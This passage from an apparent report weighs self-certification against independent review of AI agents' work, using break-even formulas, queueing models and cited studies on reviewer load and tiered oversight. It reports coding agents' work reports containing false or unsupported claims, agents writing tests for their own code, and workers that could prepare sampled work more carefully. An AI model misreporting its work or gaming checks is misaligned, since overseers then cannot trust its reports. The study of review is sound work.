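A worker that certifies its own output can deliver it as soon as it finishes. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured average AI review times of 2 to 12 minutes for a single code change, which can be longer than an agent takes to write one. In an example from Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, an agent generates 500 lines of code in five seconds and an engineer needs 30 minutes to review them thoroughly. The company expects engineers with a long queue to start approving changes without checking them properly, or to argue about style.

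The worker has also read the sources and tried approaches that failed, so an auditor must either repeat some of that work or judge without it. Missing context makes reviewing harder. Yang and colleagues found that a reviewer's odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the code change as when finding it required checking other files, running the program or knowing the project.

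Automated tests can check many things without a reviewer, such as whether code compiles, a column of figures adds up, or a cited page contains a given number. Thoughtworks recommends writing such tests and limits before the agent starts, instead of having people read every change afterwards.

Finally, many errors are easy to undo or do little harm. Programmers can reverse a merged change with a single command, and a wrong figure in a rough draft matters little if somebody will check it later anyway. If one output in 20 has an error that costs $2 to correct, errors cost an average of $0.10 per output, so a $0.50 review costs five times as much as it could save.

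These arguments are weaker for work like the section on Poland. An error is easy to undo only once somebody notices it, and the invented figure looks like a researched one. By the time anybody notices, the orchestrator may have used it to rank the five countries. The worker's knowledge of the task also includes any mistaken assumption that caused the error, and its tests may share that assumption. In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Danjou lets AI reviewers read his agents' code for him, but he doesn't trust a passing result when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. A builder also can't rely on the worker to report problems, because 37% of the coding agents' work reports described earlier contained a false or unsupported claim.

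### A break-even rule

Review pays when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the cost of reviewing and redoing work. Let p be the worker's error rate, d the auditor's catch rate and f its false rejection rate, as before. Let d₀ be the share of faults that the worker's own check catches, L the loss from an error that escapes, c the price of a review and k the cost of redoing an output. If the worker's check never rejects sound work, review pays when

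L × p(d − d₀) > c + k × [p(d − d₀) + (1 − p)f]

The left side is the loss avoided when the auditor catches extra faults. The right side is the cost of the review plus the cost of redoing those faulty outputs and the sound ones the auditor wrongly rejects.

The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration. The self-check catches 30% of faults, and the auditor catches 80% but rejects 10% of sound work. A missed fault costs $40, a review $0.50 and a redo $2.

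| Per output | Worker errs 10% of the time | Worker errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that review prevents | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| Price of the review | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Redoing the extra faulty work | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Redoing sound work | $0.18 | $0.20 |
| Total cost of review | $0.78 | $0.71 |

Review is clearly worthwhile with the first worker, but with the second, more reliable worker it costs more than three times what it saves. The cost and savings are equal at an error rate of about 3.6%. With the second worker, over 90% of the auditor's rejections are mistakes, and review would save money only if an escaped error cost more than about $142.

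The rule assumes that every redo succeeds. If the worker instead retries until its output passes, with the same error rate each time, the break-even point rises to 4.4%. At a 10% error rate, review then saves $1.92 and costs $0.95. Review also costs more than it saves when the error rate exceeds about 92%, because the worker makes many attempts and most of what the auditor accepts is still wrong.

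L, the average cost of an escaped error, is the hardest number to estimate because a few very expensive errors can account for most of it. If one escaped error in a thousand costs $100,000, it adds $100 to L. A builder who looks only at typical errors could therefore wrongly conclude that review costs more than it saves.

### What reviews cost in a test

Yang and colleagues report measured prices to compare with the invented ones. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change introduced a bug that people later found and fixed. An AI reviewer receives the change and the rest of the code, without being told there is a bug, and lists its findings in order of severity. Other models then judge whether any of the top five findings describes the known bug.

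The last column applies the break-even rule to three of the reviewers, assuming the worker errs 10% of the time and using the other numbers from the illustration.

| Reviewer | Average price per review | Known bugs in the top five findings | Loss per escaped error at which review starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $0.13 | 44% | $24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.62 | 56% | $33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $2.97 | 72% | $77 |

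It is therefore realistic to expect a review to cost about $0.50, but not to expect a review at that price to catch 80% of faults. Cloudflare's average price of $1.19 is in the same range. If each escaped error costs $40, either of the cheaper reviewers would pay for itself, but Opus 5 would not. Opus 5 becomes the best of the three only when an escaped error costs more than about $148.

These thresholds are rough. A reviewer that describes a bug won't necessarily reject the change. The benchmark doesn't measure false rejections, so the calculation assumes a rate of 10% for all three. Results were up to 25.5% worse on two large private codebases at one company, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project.

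Better instructions can improve a review as much as extra agents do, for far less money, so it makes sense for a builder to try them first. A prompt that encouraged the reviewer to explore more widely improved results by up to 5.8% for about 10% more money. Using several agents per review improved them by 4.7% at more than five times the price.

### Waiting for the auditor

The break-even rule doesn't count the time submissions wait for review. Suppose submissions reach one auditor at random times, at an average rate of λ per hour, and the auditor can review an average of μ per hour, with review times that also vary at random. In the standard model of such a queue, a submission takes an average of 1/(μ − λ) hours from its arrival to the end of its review.

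An auditor that can handle 24 submissions an hour needs 2.5 minutes for each. If 20 arrive per hour, each takes 15 minutes on average to get through review, most of it waiting. If 22 arrive, the average doubles to 30 minutes because the auditor's spare capacity is halved, from four reviews an hour to two.

Retries can use up the auditor's remaining capacity. With the auditor from the illustration and a worker that errs 10% of the time, each part needs about 1.2 reviews, as in the earlier retry example, so 20 new parts an hour become 24.1 submissions. Even at 24 an hour, the auditor has no spare capacity and the queue keeps growing. More than half of these retries follow false rejections. Without those rejections, the auditor would receive 21.7 submissions an hour and could keep up.

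The size of submissions matters too. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model teams that review AI output, and use a more general formula for the average wait before a review begins:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the auditor's time spent reviewing, and c² (unrelated to the price c above) measures how much review times vary. With 20 submissions an hour, ρ is 5/6. The random review times in the example give c² = 1, and the wait is 12.5 minutes. If every review took exactly 2.5 minutes, c² would be 0 and the wait would fall to 6.25 minutes. Splitting very large submissions can therefore shorten the queue even if the total review time stays the same.

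A builder can also run several copies of an AI auditor. Two copies sharing one queue would handle the 24.1 submissions an hour in an average of about 3.3 minutes each. Under one rule, they still count as one central auditor.

Parallel auditors shorten the wait, but they don't reduce the resources each review uses or improve its quality. Each part still gets one review, and copies of one model are likely to miss the same kinds of fault. Their verdicts can also differ, so a borderline part may pass or fail depending on which copy reviews it. The combined report still has to wait for its slowest part.

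Human reviewers are much harder to add. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for managing review in high-risk fields, proves that if review capacity is fixed and demand keeps growing at a steady rate, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of work admitted to review falls towards zero. A gate that requires human review of everything therefore has to slow the workers down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. Above that load, the system should delay work, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

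In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, busy reviewers may choose what to check. A reviewer should check a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds θ/(κK), where K is the loss from an escaped error, κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk, and θ is the loss from delaying everything else in the queue. This is another break-even rule, but its threshold rises with congestion. In one calculated example, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. The reviewer then skips drafts with almost a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and spends less time on those it does check. A mandatory gate prevents reviewers from skipping drafts, but they can still shorten their reviews.

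### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests per month as in early 2025. Total volume had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

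| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled per reviewer. These approvals therefore made up most of the added load.

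Coarse measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that such measures miss defects nobody has noticed. Defenders of self-certification could cite the result because human review became rarer without visible harm, but the company didn't test going without review. It mostly replaced human review with AI review, which expanded at the same time.

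Careful human review never fully returned to its earlier speed. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of changes through careful human review, and late in the study it began approving some automatically after an AI review. It also had many new codebases and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output and less pressure on reviewers.

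### Whether people look less closely

It is harder to establish whether people approve with less scrutiny as volume grows, because none of these field studies counted the faults that reviewers missed. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review among people's earliest to 0.79 among their latest.

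The typical time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust does, because people who approved more also commented less. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents' code had improved, and the study didn't measure code quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same rise and examines the wording of comments, but it uses the same dataset, so it isn't independent confirmation.

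*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports a trend in the other direction. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. Both results can be true, because people can review more pull requests while examining each one less closely.

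Agarwal and colleagues also found that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

Missing records are another problem. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.38% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, but people may have read some of them without leaving a comment. A gate that logs every verdict would show whether a review took place. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known errors in the work reviewers receive to find out how closely they check it.

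### Reviewing only some of the work

A builder can review a random sample of outputs, or only the riskiest ones, instead of all or none. Suppose a job has 1,000 parts, 200 difficult and 800 routine. The worker gets 15% of the difficult parts and 1% of the routine parts wrong. The other numbers are the same as in the break-even illustration.

| Arrangement | Parts accepted without review | Faults that escape | Total cost of faults, reviews and redoing |
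|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | all 1,000 | 26.6 | $1,087 |
| Random sample of a fifth | 800, chosen by chance | 22.8 | $1,081 |
| Review of difficult parts only | the 800 routine parts | 11.6 | $651 |
| Review of everything | none | 7.6 | $1,057 |

Reviewing only the difficult parts is by far the cheapest arrangement here. Extending review to the routine parts costs another $406 and prevents four more faults, or about $100 per fault. This might be worth it for a medical report but not for an internal draft.

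**Random sampling** prevents few errors, since the system accepts everything outside the sample without review. It is more useful for measuring how well the workers perform. An auditor with an 80% catch rate who checks 50 of 1,000 parts has a 98.5% chance of finding at least one real fault if the worker errs on 10% of parts, but only a 33% chance if the worker errs on 1%. Sampling therefore detects common problems quickly but can easily miss rare ones. The system should choose the sample after the workers submit, so that they can't prepare sampled work more carefully.

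A failed sample can also have consequences for work outside it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors select pieces of AI-assisted research and question the people responsible, who can't use AI to answer. If those people don't understand the work well enough, they would have to pause its development and any release that depends on it until they do. Repeated failures would lead to wider restrictions. Bodkin and colleagues expect the audits to detect systematic problems with modest overhead, but they haven't yet measured the overhead or the detection rate. The auditors would also choose important pieces of work, so the results wouldn't give an unbiased error rate.

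**Review by risk tier** improves on random sampling only if the 200 parts the system selects are riskier than the rest. As with the checks on split votes in the nine-worker model, the signal has to point to outputs that are likely to be wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests letting an automated policy approve low-risk, reversible actions, while people review actions that are irreversible, unusual or high-impact, or about which the agent has low confidence. Because no person would review the low-risk actions, the worker shouldn't set the risk level.

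Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built such a system for judging the safety of medical cases. A router assigns AI agents with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist to three tiers. Agents in the first tier assess the risk, state their confidence and say whether the case should go higher. A case is escalated if any one agent requests it or the tier jointly decides to, though the next tier can send it back. A final agent then writes the assessment from all the opinions. The higher tiers don't review cases that nobody escalates, so a fault that the whole first tier misses can reach the final assessment.

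With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this system scored 62.0% on medical triage, compared with 57.1% for the best alternatives. Removing the first tier hurt safety more than removing either of the others, and putting the more capable models in that tier worked better than using them in later tiers. This makes sense because the first tier determines what reaches the others. Requests for human help often came from agents that were very confident but considered the case high-risk, so a rule that escalated only uncertain cases would have missed them. The benchmark scores don't measure how many faulty cases stopped at the first tier, which a builder would need to know before accepting first-tier decisions without further review.

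**Automatic checks** can run before review in any of these arrangements. GitLab recommends running fixed-rule checks while the agent is still writing, when a fault takes seconds to correct, because a fault found in review requires another round of review. If everything that passes then goes to the auditor, the system accepts nothing without review, and the auditor doesn't spend time on code that fails to compile. If the system instead accepts work because it passed, no reviewer sees it, so the tests have to cover everything that matters. Danjou relies heavily on such tests but says that people still have to read the tests that agents generate.

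Good automatic checks also make the auditor less valuable. In the illustration, checks that lowered the worker's error rate from 10% to below 3.6% would leave too few faults to justify review. The remaining faults would be those that tests can't detect, such as a real figure from an unsuitable source, and the auditor may catch fewer than 80% of them. A builder who adds automatic checks should therefore remeasure the error rate and the catch rate before deciding whether to keep reviewing everything.
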